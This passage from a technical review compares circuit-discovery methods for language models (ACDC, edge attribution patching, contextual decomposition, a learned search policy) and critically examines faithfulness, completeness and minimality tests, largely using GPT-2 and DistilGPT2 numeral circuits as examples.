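Lan and colleagues' search is a coarser version of ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), the method that Conmy and colleagues introduced. ACDC can start from the full graph, with the heads already split, and works backwards from the output. At each node it cuts the incoming edges one at a time. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ the current subgraph and $H_{\text{new}}$ the subgraph without the edge, it makes the cut permanent when

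$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distillation loss, here between two versions of the same model.

Unlike the 80% rule, this threshold applies to each cut separately, so a thousand cuts that each do slightly less than $\tau$ of damage could together do almost $1{,}000\tau$.

The two searches also treat harmful edges differently. Removing an edge that works against the correct numeral raises the logit difference, so Lan and colleagues' search discards it. But removing it also moves the output away from the full model's, which raises the divergence, so ACDC may keep it. An ACDC circuit therefore comes closer to describing everything the model does on the prompt, including its mistakes. ACDC would be useful for the student on indirect object identification, where the student's negative logit difference makes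 a percentage threshold meaningless but the divergence is still well defined. The resulting circuit would describe whatever the student does instead of the task.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2's roughly 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component in the manual one. But Conmy and colleagues found the method was sensitive to its settings. On two tiny transformers built to carry out known algorithms, it did badly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In one experiment, the order in which it tested a node's incoming edges changed the result.

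### Estimating every edge at once: EAP and EAP-IG

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing the edges separately. It estimates how much each cut would change a loss $L$, such as the negative of the logit difference:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

Each edge's score is the product of two factors. The first is the change in the sender's output between the clean and corrupted prompts. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt, which measures how much a small change in that input would affect the loss. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all the edges, whereas patching needs a separate run for each edge. A greedy search can then build a circuit from the scores.

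The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the clean value to the corrupted one. Attention often breaks this assumption. For example, a head might divide its attention between the last numeral and one other token, with a weight of 0.99 on the numeral. If corrupting the query lowers the numeral's score by 6 relative to the other token, the weight falls by 0.79, to about 0.20. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.06, because the weight barely changes with the score near 0.99.

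Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, and average the gradient over the blends:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. They use $m = 5$ steps. In the example above, if the head's score moves evenly from one prompt to the other, five steps would give an estimated fall of 0.69, much closer to the true value.

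The blends also permit the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss. Plain EAP can't use it, because the unpatched model matches itself exactly on the clean prompt and the gradient is zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, including indirect object identification and greater-than. They aimed for circuits that kept 1–2% of the model's edges and recovered at least 85% of its performance. Circuits from EAP-IG preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP. Circuits based on actual patching sometimes preserved it better than either.

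All these scores measure each edge separately in an otherwise intact model, so backups can hide an important connection. For example, T-L0-H1 matters far less for numerals in the intact teacher than in the pruned circuit, so EAP-IG could give its outgoing edges low scores even if the finished circuit would need them. ACDC tests each edge after earlier cuts, so it can detect when removing one route has made another important.

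### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) splits an activation into the part due to a chosen sender and everything else, then carries the two parts separately through each later layer. The size of the sender's part at the receiver shows how much the sender contributed to it. CD-T needs neither gradients nor a separate patched run for every edge.

Non-linear steps make the decomposition difficult. When a head multiplies a query by a key, each is the sum of a part from the sender and a part from everything else, so some terms in the product involve both. CD-T needs a rule for dividing these terms, and a different rule would give different contributions. A CD-T score is therefore a share of an activation under a chosen rule, while a path-patching score is the measured effect of a replacement.

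### Learning to search

These methods all start from scratch on each new task. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single small network, called the policy, to choose which edges to cut on twelve variants of three tasks. EAP-IG first reduces the graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step the policy can then cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all of one component's remaining outgoing edges, or stop. It receives a reward for leaving fewer edges and a penalty if the circuit's output moves too far from the full model's.

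The trained policy also found circuits for seven tasks that it hadn't seen. Khadka compared the methods by looking for the smallest circuit from each that closed at least 90% of the gap between an empty circuit and the full model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Three of the ten results were:

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 84 edges, 4,383 runs | 100 edges | 464 edges, 2,529 runs |
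| Indirect object identification | 211 edges, 11,918 runs | 1,000 edges | 1,123 edges, 2,528 runs |
| Simple syllogism | 108 edges, 7,682 runs | target not reached with 3,000 | 290 edges, 2,446 runs |

(The EAP-IG circuits use scores based on the logit difference. Choosing edges from those scores takes no further runs.)

ACDC found the smallest circuit on nine of the ten tasks. The policy's lower run count excludes about 600,000 training runs, and adapting the policy to a new task such as the syllogism took roughly 40,000 more. Khadka therefore claims only that a search procedure can be learned and reused, not that it reduces total computation.

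The policy found some useful edges that EAP-IG had scored too low. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in the policy's circuits ranked too low to appear in a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone, and deleting them made the circuit less accurate on nine of the ten tasks.

Circuit size also depends heavily on the method. For greater-than in the same model, the counts range from 68 edges in Conmy and colleagues' ACDC circuit to 464 in the policy's circuit. A difference that large between teacher and student would mean little unless the same search, with the same settings, had produced both circuits.

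Even identical settings can affect the two models differently. A limit of 3,000 edges keeps about 9% of GPT-2's graph but would keep about 40% of DistilGPT2's. The policy would therefore search a much larger share of the student's graph and be more likely to find its weak connections. Khadka tested the policy only on GPT-2 small.

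## Testing the drawn circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit diagram shows the parts of the model that one search kept at one threshold. Before comparing two diagrams, researchers need to know how well each accounts for its model's behavior. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for this and applied them to their circuit for indirect object identification. All three compare the model's average logit difference when different sets of components are ablated.

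### The three criteria

As before, $F(C)$ is the average logit difference of the circuit $C$ alone, and $F(M)$ is that of the intact model. $C \setminus K$ is the part of $C$ that remains after the researcher also ablates a subset $K$.

Faithfulness requires the circuit alone to perform about as well as the whole model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \ \text{ is small}$$

On Wang and colleagues' prompts, GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 3.56. Their circuit's was 0.46 lower, so it kept 87% of the model's value. Many researchers report this ratio, $F(C)/F(M)$, instead of the gap.

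Completeness requires the circuit and the model to go on agreeing when the researcher removes the same components from both:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \ \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Everything outside the circuit is ablated on the left side of the formula but still works on the right. If something outside the circuit can compensate for the loss of $K$, the model will do better than the circuit. With $K$ empty, the formula reduces to the faithfulness test, so a complete circuit must also be faithful.

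Minimality requires every component to matter in at least one situation. For each $v$ in $C$ there must be some subset $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \ \text{ is large}$$

The definitions don't say how small or large these gaps have to be, so each researcher has to choose a cut-off.

### When one head can replace another

Suppose a model has two interchangeable heads, A and B. Its logit difference is 4 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. A circuit containing only A scores 4, the same as the model, so it is perfectly faithful. Ablating A in both the circuit and the model drops the circuit to 0, but the model still scores 4 because B works. The circuit is therefore incomplete, with a gap as large as the model's whole logit difference.

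A circuit with both heads agrees with the model whichever of them the researcher removes. B can look unnecessary, because removing it doesn't change the circuit's score while A is present, so the minimality criterion allows the researcher to ablate other components first. If the researcher first ablates $K = \{A\}$, removing B lowers the score from 4 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit.

GPT-2 has backups of this kind. In the circuit for indirect object identification, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as backups. Even T-L10-H7, which normally works against the correct name, supported it after the ablation. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that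 randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that can cope with the loss.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe a circuit as a combination of logic gates. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and each input to an ADDER gate contributes part of the output. A search by ablation keeps every input to the AND and ADDER gates but can discard all but one input to an OR gate. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, because it lacks the backup inputs.

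Activation patching has the opposite weakness. It finds both inputs of an OR gate, because restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the score back, but it can miss an input of an AND gate, because restoring that input alone does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore run both kinds of search and compare the results. Edges that only ablation finds belong to AND gates, those that only patching finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches have to be about equally strict, or some ADDER edges will be misclassified.

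### Choosing which subsets to remove

A circuit with 28 components has about 268 million subsets, too many to test completeness on every one. Wang and colleagues chose subsets in three ways. They drew ten at random, removed whole classes of heads (such as all the name movers), and ran a greedy search that added one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the classes gave only small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The subsets it found mixed heads from different classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them.

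They ran the same tests on a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the correct name. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the fuller circuit's 0.46, so a researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred it. But when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. Under the greedy search, both circuits did about equally badly.

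The drops that Lan and Barez published for five heads allow a small completeness test of the numeral circuit in GPT-2. As percentages of the intact model's logit difference, the scores are:

| Head removed | Model | Circuit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 81.0 | 19.0 |
| T-L0-H1 | 95.4 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| T-L1-H5 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 27.2 |
| T-L4-H4 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 32.8 |
| T-L7-H11 | 52.8 | 47.3 | 5.5 |
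| T-L9-H1 | 91.2 | 52.7 | 38.5 |

(The circuit column treats each published drop as a share of the circuit's own 81.0%. If the drops are percentage points of the intact model's score instead, the gaps are wider.)

The numeral circuit is incomplete, as removing a single head shows. Without T-L0-H1, the model performs almost normally but the circuit loses nearly half its score, so something outside the circuit must be making up for the loss in the model. T-L7-H11 is the exception, since removing it lowers the model's score by 47% and the circuit's by 42%.

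This kind of test would be especially useful for comparing a teacher with its student. Suppose the teacher has heads A and B, and the student has only a counterpart of A. Pruning could produce a faithful one-head circuit for each model, and the two diagrams would look alike. Removing that head from both the model and its circuit would reveal the difference, because only the teacher has another head that could still perform the task. Haskins and Adams conclude that DistilGPT2 lacks the backup heads its teacher has, but they do not report this test.

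### The checks on GPT-2 and DistilGPT2

Haskins and Adams report two other checks on their numeral circuits. In one, which can be called the keep-only test, they ablate everything outside the circuit. In the other, the removal test, they ablate the circuit and leave everything else intact. The logit differences were:

| Model | Intact | Circuit only | Circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6.12 | 5.0 (18.99% lower) | −0.28 |
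| Student | 3.75 | 3.0 (19.88% lower) | −0.31 |

Haskins and Adams take the keep-only result as evidence of completeness and the removal result as evidence of faithfulness. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the keep-only test measures faithfulness. Chen and colleagues, following several other studies, use the removal test to measure completeness, because testing too few subsets can give a misleading answer. Haskins and Adams therefore reverse both labels. When they call a circuit complete, they mean that it keeps about 80% of the logit difference on its own.

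The teacher's 18.99% also matches Lan and Barez's published result, in which the circuit kept 81.01%. Since the drops for individual heads match too, this is probably the same circuit measured on the same data, so the match shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

The removal test does cover one subset in the completeness criterion, the one where $K$ is the whole circuit. For that subset, the criterion compares $F(M \setminus C)$ with $F(\varnothing)$, the score when every head and MLP is ablated. Haskins and Adams don't give $F(\varnothing)$, but it is probably close to zero, because a model with every component fixed at its corrupted mean has no information about which numeral comes next. If the model slightly favours smaller numerals, which are more common in text, the score will be a little below zero. The scores of −0.28 and −0.31 fit that explanation, so both circuits probably pass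 for this one subset.

However, a circuit can pass the removal test even if it omits a backup. Suppose that heads A and B can each find the last numeral, and that an MLP then adds one. The model needs the MLP and at least one of the heads, so a circuit made of A and the MLP is faithful. Removing that circuit leaves B, which can't produce the answer without the MLP, so the score collapses and the circuit passes. Ablating only A reveals the omission, because the circuit's score falls to zero while the full model, which still has B, is unharmed.

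This may well be the situation in GPT-2. The teacher circuits in Haskins and Adams's threshold sweep contain 10 or 11 of the model's 12 MLPs, and removing MLP 9 alone from the intact model reduces the logit difference by 71.33%. Removing almost any set of components that included those MLPs would cause a collapse. Llama-3.1-8B and its student Minitron, a larger pair that Haskins and Adams also tested on numerals, provide an even clearer example. In each model, ablating either MLP 0 or MLP 1 alone eliminates the whole logit difference, so a "circuit" containing only MLP 0 would pass the removal test.

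A control would make both tests more informative. The researcher could repeat the removal test, ablating the same MLPs with an equal number of randomly chosen heads. If the score fell as far, the test would give no evidence for the particular heads in the circuit. The control for the keep-only test would keep the same MLPs and random heads. Haskins and Adams report neither control.

### The threshold sweep

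Haskins and Adams extracted the circuit at five thresholds, from an allowed loss of 10% to 30%, to see whether their findings depended on the threshold. These circuits are the teacher's, since they contain more MLPs than the student's six.

| Threshold | Score the search must keep | Score the circuit kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 91.9% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 85.1% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 80.1% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 75.8% |
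| 0.30 | 70% | 70.7% |

Because of the rule for stopping the search, the circuit's score is never more than two percentage points above the minimum. The 80.1% therefore shows that the search ran as intended. The search would have produced a score close to 80% for almost any network with enough components of small effect, whether or not the remaining circuit made sense.

The main keep-only results of 81.01% and 80.12% would also be much better evidence if they came from prompts that were not used in the search. The first sweep alone involves 156 decisions about the teacher, based on 100 prompts, and some of those decisions may depend on peculiarities of these prompts. If the circuit still kept about 80% on new prompts, the choice of components would carry over, but if it kept only 60%, the search would have fitted the circuit to its own sample. Haskins and Adams mention no separate prompts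 for these checks, although the dataset they drew on has 1,536 numeral prompts. Prompts with different wording would be an even harder test.

The circuit has 28 to 30 nodes at every threshold in the sweep, and 18 or 19 of them are heads. Removing it always leaves a logit difference of about 4% of the original. The main check gave −0.28, which is −4.6% of the original, so the 4% figure may be missing a minus sign. Haskins and Adams conclude that the search finds the same core mechanism each time.

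Neither result establishes that this is true, though it may be. Two circuits with 28 nodes can contain different nodes, and the removal test would probably give a similar result for any circuit that contains the important MLPs. A list of the nodes that appear at all five thresholds would show whether it is true. The list would also help compare the models, because a match between a teacher head and a student head means more if both heads are in their circuits at every threshold.

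### Whether every node is necessary

Haskins and Adams don't test minimality separately. They argue that it follows from the pruning rule, because ablating any component they kept causes a drop of at least 20%, which would take the circuit below the required score.

If the search used a cumulative threshold, as it very likely did, the components it keeps need not each be worth 20%. Nine of the 14 heads in Lan and Barez's numeral circuit fall short of that figure. Lan and colleagues say that the search usually can't remove a component worth 20% unless the component has backups, but this doesn't imply that every component the search keeps is worth 20%.

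Haskins and Adams's own data also support this. When they ablated each of the teacher's 156 components on 384 prompts, the average drop was 3.06%, which makes a total of about 477 percentage points. If all of the circuit's nodes, at least 28, had caused drops of 20% or more, those drops alone would have totaled at least 560 points. The two figures are compatible only if ablating other components improved the score by a total of at least 83 points.

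Their conclusion still holds, but only because the search stops when removing any remaining node would take the score below the minimum. This guarantees very little about how much each node matters. A circuit that keeps 80.1% with a minimum of 80% could include a node whose removal lowers the score by only 0.2 percentage points, or about 0.01 units of logit difference in the teacher. The smallest drop Lan and Barez found, 4.09%, is well above that, but the pruning rule didn't ensure it.

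A statistical test can help determine which effects are negligible. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compares each edge in the circuit with a random edge added to the circuit. If removing the original edge changes the score no more than removing the random one, the original edge is probably unnecessary. The test assumes that each edge matters unless the data refute this. It also corrects for the number of edges tested, so with 100 edges and an overall significance level of 5%, each edge is tested at 0.05%. This correction protects useful edges from removal by chance, but it also lets a large circuit pass with many useless edges.

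The same work proposes a stricter test of faithfulness, in which the circuit and the model should be equally likely to outperform each other. The numeral circuits would almost certainly fail this test, since they lose about a fifth of the logit difference by design.

None of this accounts for backups, which look unnecessary when a researcher removes them one at a time. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used a version of the minimality test that accounts for backups to study how Llama-7B keeps track of objects in boxes. A prompt says which object is in each of seven boxes and ends with something like "Box F contains the". Path patching ranked the heads by their effect but gave no natural cut-off, so the researchers started with 90 heads in four groups of 50, 10, 25 and 5.

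They then tested each head $v$ as follows:

1. Pair $v$ with every other head in its group. For each pair, measure how much accuracy the circuit loses when $v$ goes too, after the other head has already gone.
2. Rank the other heads by that loss, and put up to the top 30% of them into a subset $K$.
3. Ablate $K$, and measure how much $v$ improves the accuracy of what is left:

$$\frac{F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))}{F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))}$$

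4. Discard $v$ if the improvement is less than 1%.

Here $F$ is accuracy instead of logit difference. The ranking selects the heads whose absence makes $v$ most important, which will usually include any head that can do the same job as $v$. With the interchangeable heads A and B, the subset for B would contain A, so B would stay in the circuit. Wang and colleagues mostly used a head's entire class as $K$, which would not have worked here because no single head could make up for the loss of the other 49 in the largest group.

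The test removed 18 heads and left 72, in groups of 40, 7, 20 and 5. But the 1% cut-off was lenient. Prakash and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 prompts, so one extra correct answer raises it by 0.2 percentage points. If the circuit without $K$ and $v$ gets at most 20% of prompts right, one extra correct answer is enough for $v$ to reach the 1% cut-off. Some of the 72 heads may have been kept by chance.

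The finished circuit matched the full model's accuracy of 66%, while random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. But the circuit wasn't complete. When the researchers removed the group of 40 heads from both the model and the circuit, the model still got 19% of the prompts right and the circuit got none. Removing the group of 7 left the model at 23% and the circuit at 2%. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the circuit is missing some heads that the model normally uses, or that backup heads outside the circuit become active only when other heads are removed.

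## Why the same circuit can pass one test and fail another

Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification kept 87% of GPT-2's logit difference, but that figure depends on how they ran the test. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders tested the same circuit in several other ways and got some lower scores and some above 100%.

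A researcher testing a circuit must decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what values to replace them with, and at which token positions. The researcher must also decide whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two made all these choices the same way.

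Haskins and Adams used the same procedure for the teacher and the student, which rules out the cruder mismatches. But the same procedure can still affect two models differently, and another procedure might have ranked their circuits differently.

### The replacement value

Wang and colleagues replaced each head outside the circuit with its mean over prompts that contain three different names, so that neither of the original names is favoured. When Miller and colleagues took the replacement from a single such prompt instead, the circuit's score fell clearly if they ablated nodes, but the fall could have been due to chance if they ablated edges. The score rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts, probably because a mean over only a few still depends on the particular names in them.

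Miller and colleagues also explained ACDC's odd results on two tiny transformers, where it recovered the known circuits when it replaced activations with zeros but not when it replaced them with activations from corrupted prompts. One of these transformers computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only useful information one of its edges carries is each token's position, which is the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. Replacing the clean activation with a corrupted one changes nothing that matters, so the search discards the edge. Zeros destroy the position information, so the search keeps the edge. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues counted only the edges that matter under corrupted activations, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Which circuit is correct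 depends on whether the task includes working out positions.

A badly chosen replacement can make a test useless. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a model with 1,152 attention heads, learns arbitrary labels from its prompt. The prompt lists sentences with labels, such as "foo" after pleasant ones and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ends with a sentence for the model to label. Their score, the margin, is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other. They kept the heads in their circuit and replaced the output of all the others at the final position, first with means over ordinary text and then with outputs from matched prompts that used the same two labels. The margins, for rare words and for symbols like "foo" as labels, were:

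| Heads kept | Ordinary text (rare / symbol) | Matched prompts (rare / symbol) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.13 / 0.55 | 1.14 / 0.55 |
| Circuit | −0.79 / −0.88 | 0.67 / 0.27 |
| Random heads, about as many | −0.83 / −0.79 | 0.16 / −0.10 |
| None | −0.82 / −0.81 | 0.19 / −0.14 |

(The circuit had 67 heads in the first test and 79 in the second.)

When the other heads' outputs are replaced with their means over ordinary text, the circuit does no better than random heads or no heads at all. These means were 2.5 times as far from the heads' own outputs as means from the task's prompts, and using them for about a thousand heads gave the late layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. When the means come from matched prompts, the circuit clearly beats the random heads. Gao and Gao say it keeps about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label, but the figures in the table work out to 59% for rare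 words and 49% for symbols.

Even the matched replacement was easy to get wrong. In a first version, Gao and Gao mixed prompts that used different pairs of labels, which shifted some results by up to one unit, more than the circuit's margin.

The random heads reveal the problem with the first test. Someone who had tested only the circuit would have concluded that it was worthless. The same control would show whether a student's circuit scores low because of the circuit itself or because the replacement suits the student badly.

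### Nodes, edges and positions

A circuit diagram is a hypothesis about connections, but researchers often test only its nodes. Wang and colleagues drew edges but measured faithfulness by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges absent from the diagram, the score was substantially higher. It was also higher when they kept each head only at the token positions given in the diagram. Combining the two changes follows the original hypothesis most closely, and it gave a median score well above 100%. Edge ablation cuts everything that node ablation cuts, plus the undrawn connections between the circuit's own nodes. Those connections therefore probably reduce the model's preference for the correct name on balance.

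Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a large gap in the other direction. They used ACDC to find circuits for copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then tested each circuit in two ways. The first test kept only the edges that ACDC had selected. The second kept every outgoing edge of any node that had at least one selected edge, and accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher. A circuit can thus have the right nodes and still fail when only its selected edges are kept.

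The teacher's keep-only score for the numeral diagrams probably comes from node pruning, so it provides little evidence about whether the arrows between the nodes are enough.

The choice of positions to ablate also limits what a test covers. Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the final position, so every earlier position ran normally. Their 79 heads are therefore a circuit for using information that the rest of the model has already stored at the labels. They used separate patching experiments to study how the model stores it.

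### Logit difference or accuracy

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should score a circuit by its accuracy on the task, which they call "functional faithfulness". An average logit difference can depend heavily on a few extreme prompts, and people use a model's probabilities, not its raw logits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence over the whole vocabulary penalises a circuit for changes that have nothing to do with the task.

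They also replace everything outside the circuit with zeros, which they consider the strictest test. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where guessing between the two names gives 50%, the results were:

| Method | Edges kept | Accuracy of circuit alone | Accuracy without circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, edges and weights | 2.03% | 100% | 49.2% |

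DiscoGP, the paper's own method, learns by gradient descent which edges and weights to keep. The ACDC circuit passes the removal test because the model performs at chance without it, but it fails the keep-only test because the circuit alone also performs at chance.

The comparison somewhat favors DiscoGP. ACDC chose its edges by replacing activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones. DiscoGP trained its circuits to get the right answer with those activations set to zero, which is what the test measures. Such training might also find a subnetwork that can do the task but isn't the one the model normally uses.

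Yu and colleagues reply that corrupted activations make the test too easy. They measured the cosine similarity between clean and replacement activations, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. It was 0.943 for mean activations, 0.996 for activations from another prompt in the dataset, and 0.597 for activations from an unrelated sentence. So most of the original information remains with the first two. But a corrupted prompt should differ from the clean one only in what determines the answer, so high similarity is expected. It is a problem only if the remaining information helps the model choose the right name.

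Accuracy has an advantage for the student on indirect object identification, where the logit difference is negative and a percentage of it is meaningless. But a circuit that answered every prompt correctly would poorly describe a student that slightly prefers the wrong name. Accuracy is also insensitive when a model does well. On numerals, a circuit could lose half of the teacher's logit difference and still rank the right numeral above the last one on most prompts. Reporting accuracy alongside the logit difference would cover both cases.

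### Scores above 100%

A circuit that outperforms its model usually lacks the parts of the model that work against the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied sentences whose beginnings suggest a wrong grammatical reading. For one type of sentence, the circuit's logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's, probably because the circuit lacked many of the features that favour the wrong reading.

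Gao and Gao's circuit became less faithful as it grew, by Wang and colleagues' criterion that a circuit's margin should be close to the intact model's, whether above or below it. The 79-head circuit's margin fell short of the intact model's by 0.28 for symbols and 0.47 for rare words. After Gao and Gao added 110 heads, the margin exceeded the intact model's by 0.89 and 1.26. They nevertheless call the 189-head circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining late heads raises the margin and only removing the remaining early ones still lowers it. This shows that the larger circuit contains nearly everything that raises the margin, but a complete account of the model's behaviour would also need the heads that lower it.

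A student might well lose some of the teacher's harmful heads. Scores capped at 100%, or searches that discard whatever lowers the logit difference, would hide that change.

### Averages and single prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing:

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_x[F_x(C)]}{\mathbf{E}_x[F_x(M)]} \qquad \text{rather than} \qquad \mathbf{E}_x\left[\frac{F_x(C)}{F_x(M)}\right]$$

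Here $F_x$ is the logit difference on a single prompt $x$. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The first formula gives 4/4.1, or 98%. The second averages 75% and 1,000%, which gives about 538%. The first result is close to 100% even though the circuit matches the model poorly on both prompts.

Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object identification circuit scored substantially higher under the second formula. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. The researchers recommend reporting the worst cases and the spread as well as the average.

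On the numeral task, this problem is likely to be worse for the student. Lan and colleagues kept only prompts on which GPT-2 succeeded, so the teacher's logit difference is at least ln 2, or 0.69, on every prompt. The student's may be close to zero on some prompts. Averaging the ratios could therefore give an unstable score for the student but not for the teacher, even if both circuits were equally good.

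Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the circuit a model uses on a single prompt, where there is no average to hide behind. A common score measures how far the circuit closes the gap between the corrupted and clean runs:

$$\text{NFS} = \frac{L_C - L_{M'}}{L_M - L_{M'}}$$

$L_C$ is the circuit's performance, $L_M$ is the model's, and $L_{M'}$ is the model's on the corrupted prompt. On three multiple-choice questions about marketing, circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 2.15, 1.32 and −1.57. In the first case, the model's performance was −0.04 on the clean question and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit's was 0.10. The model's two values were so close that the circuit's modest overshoot produced a score above 2.

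Wu and Barez measure the distance from the model instead:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_M - L_C}{L_M - L_{M'}}\right|,\, 1\right)$$

This bounded score is 1 for an exact match, and overshooting lowers it as much as falling short. The three circuits score 0, 0.68 and 0. The score can't distinguish a circuit just past the cutoff from one far past it, or show whether a circuit overshot or fell short, but it prevents a single unusual prompt from dominating an average.

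### Different prompts, different circuits

The prompts also affect which circuit a search finds. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, starts with the components that directly favour the right answer. When one of these is an attention head, ACC++ takes the match between the query at one token and the key at another and splits it into contributions, each from one earlier component along one direction in the residual stream. It removes the largest contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold, and records those it removed as the causes of the attention. It then does the same for the earlier heads.

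They applied it to indirect object identification with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names. The name to be predicted comes first in the opening clause in one order ("John and Daniel were working, Daniel gave a snack to") and second in the other. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clear clusters, one for each order, with no obvious grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many small clusters by wording.

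Head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2, one of the heads that copy the correct name, appears in both clusters but receives different information in each. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9 uses that mark. When the name comes first, head 9 relies on vaguer cues about repeated or parallel structure. Another language model wrote these descriptions, so Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. A circuit averaged over both orders would make head 9 appear to find the name in only one way.

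Name order also affects the faithfulness score. Miller and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' circuit scored consistently better when the correct name came second. A comparison of teacher and student therefore needs to use the same mix of prompts for both, and preferably report results separately for each prompt type.

Different circuits don't always mean different computations. In the copying study, Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only how common the words were. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, after which the model had to produce the target. They made prompts from four frequency bands, plus a control set sampled by frequency. For each condition, they ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

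The circuits for different word-frequency bands had different edges, and those for rare words were consistently larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" because their tests did not show that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. When they ran each circuit on the other bands' prompts, edges that appeared in only one band's circuit helped about as much on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also made no reliable difference.

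A test that never finds a difference would give the same result, so they also trained small transformers to follow two rules: copy from the prompt after one cue, and answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those six the method found differences in both structure and function. It could still have missed very small effects, or differences between token positions or within a single component.

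Both results can be true because Franco and colleagues changed the order of the names, which may require a different way of finding the answer, and looked at what passes along each connection, while Bayat Makou and colleagues changed something irrelevant to the copying rule. But Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuit for one order also works on the other, so part of the difference they found may not affect the answer.

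Some variation comes from the search itself. For one prompt in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez found that the circuit EAP-IG found failed to recover the model's performance, while circuits found on paraphrases of that prompt succeeded. They blame noisy gradients and the method's scoring of each edge without considering how edges combine.

### Overlap with a known circuit

Researchers often check a new circuit by counting how many of its parts also appear in an established one. Hanna and colleagues showed why this check isn't enough. Circuits from EAP overlapped heavily with circuits that researchers had found by hand, but on subject–verb agreement EAP's circuit was completely unfaithful until it had about 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0, which the task depends on. Overlap counts that edge the same as any other, so missing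 it barely lowers the overlap score.

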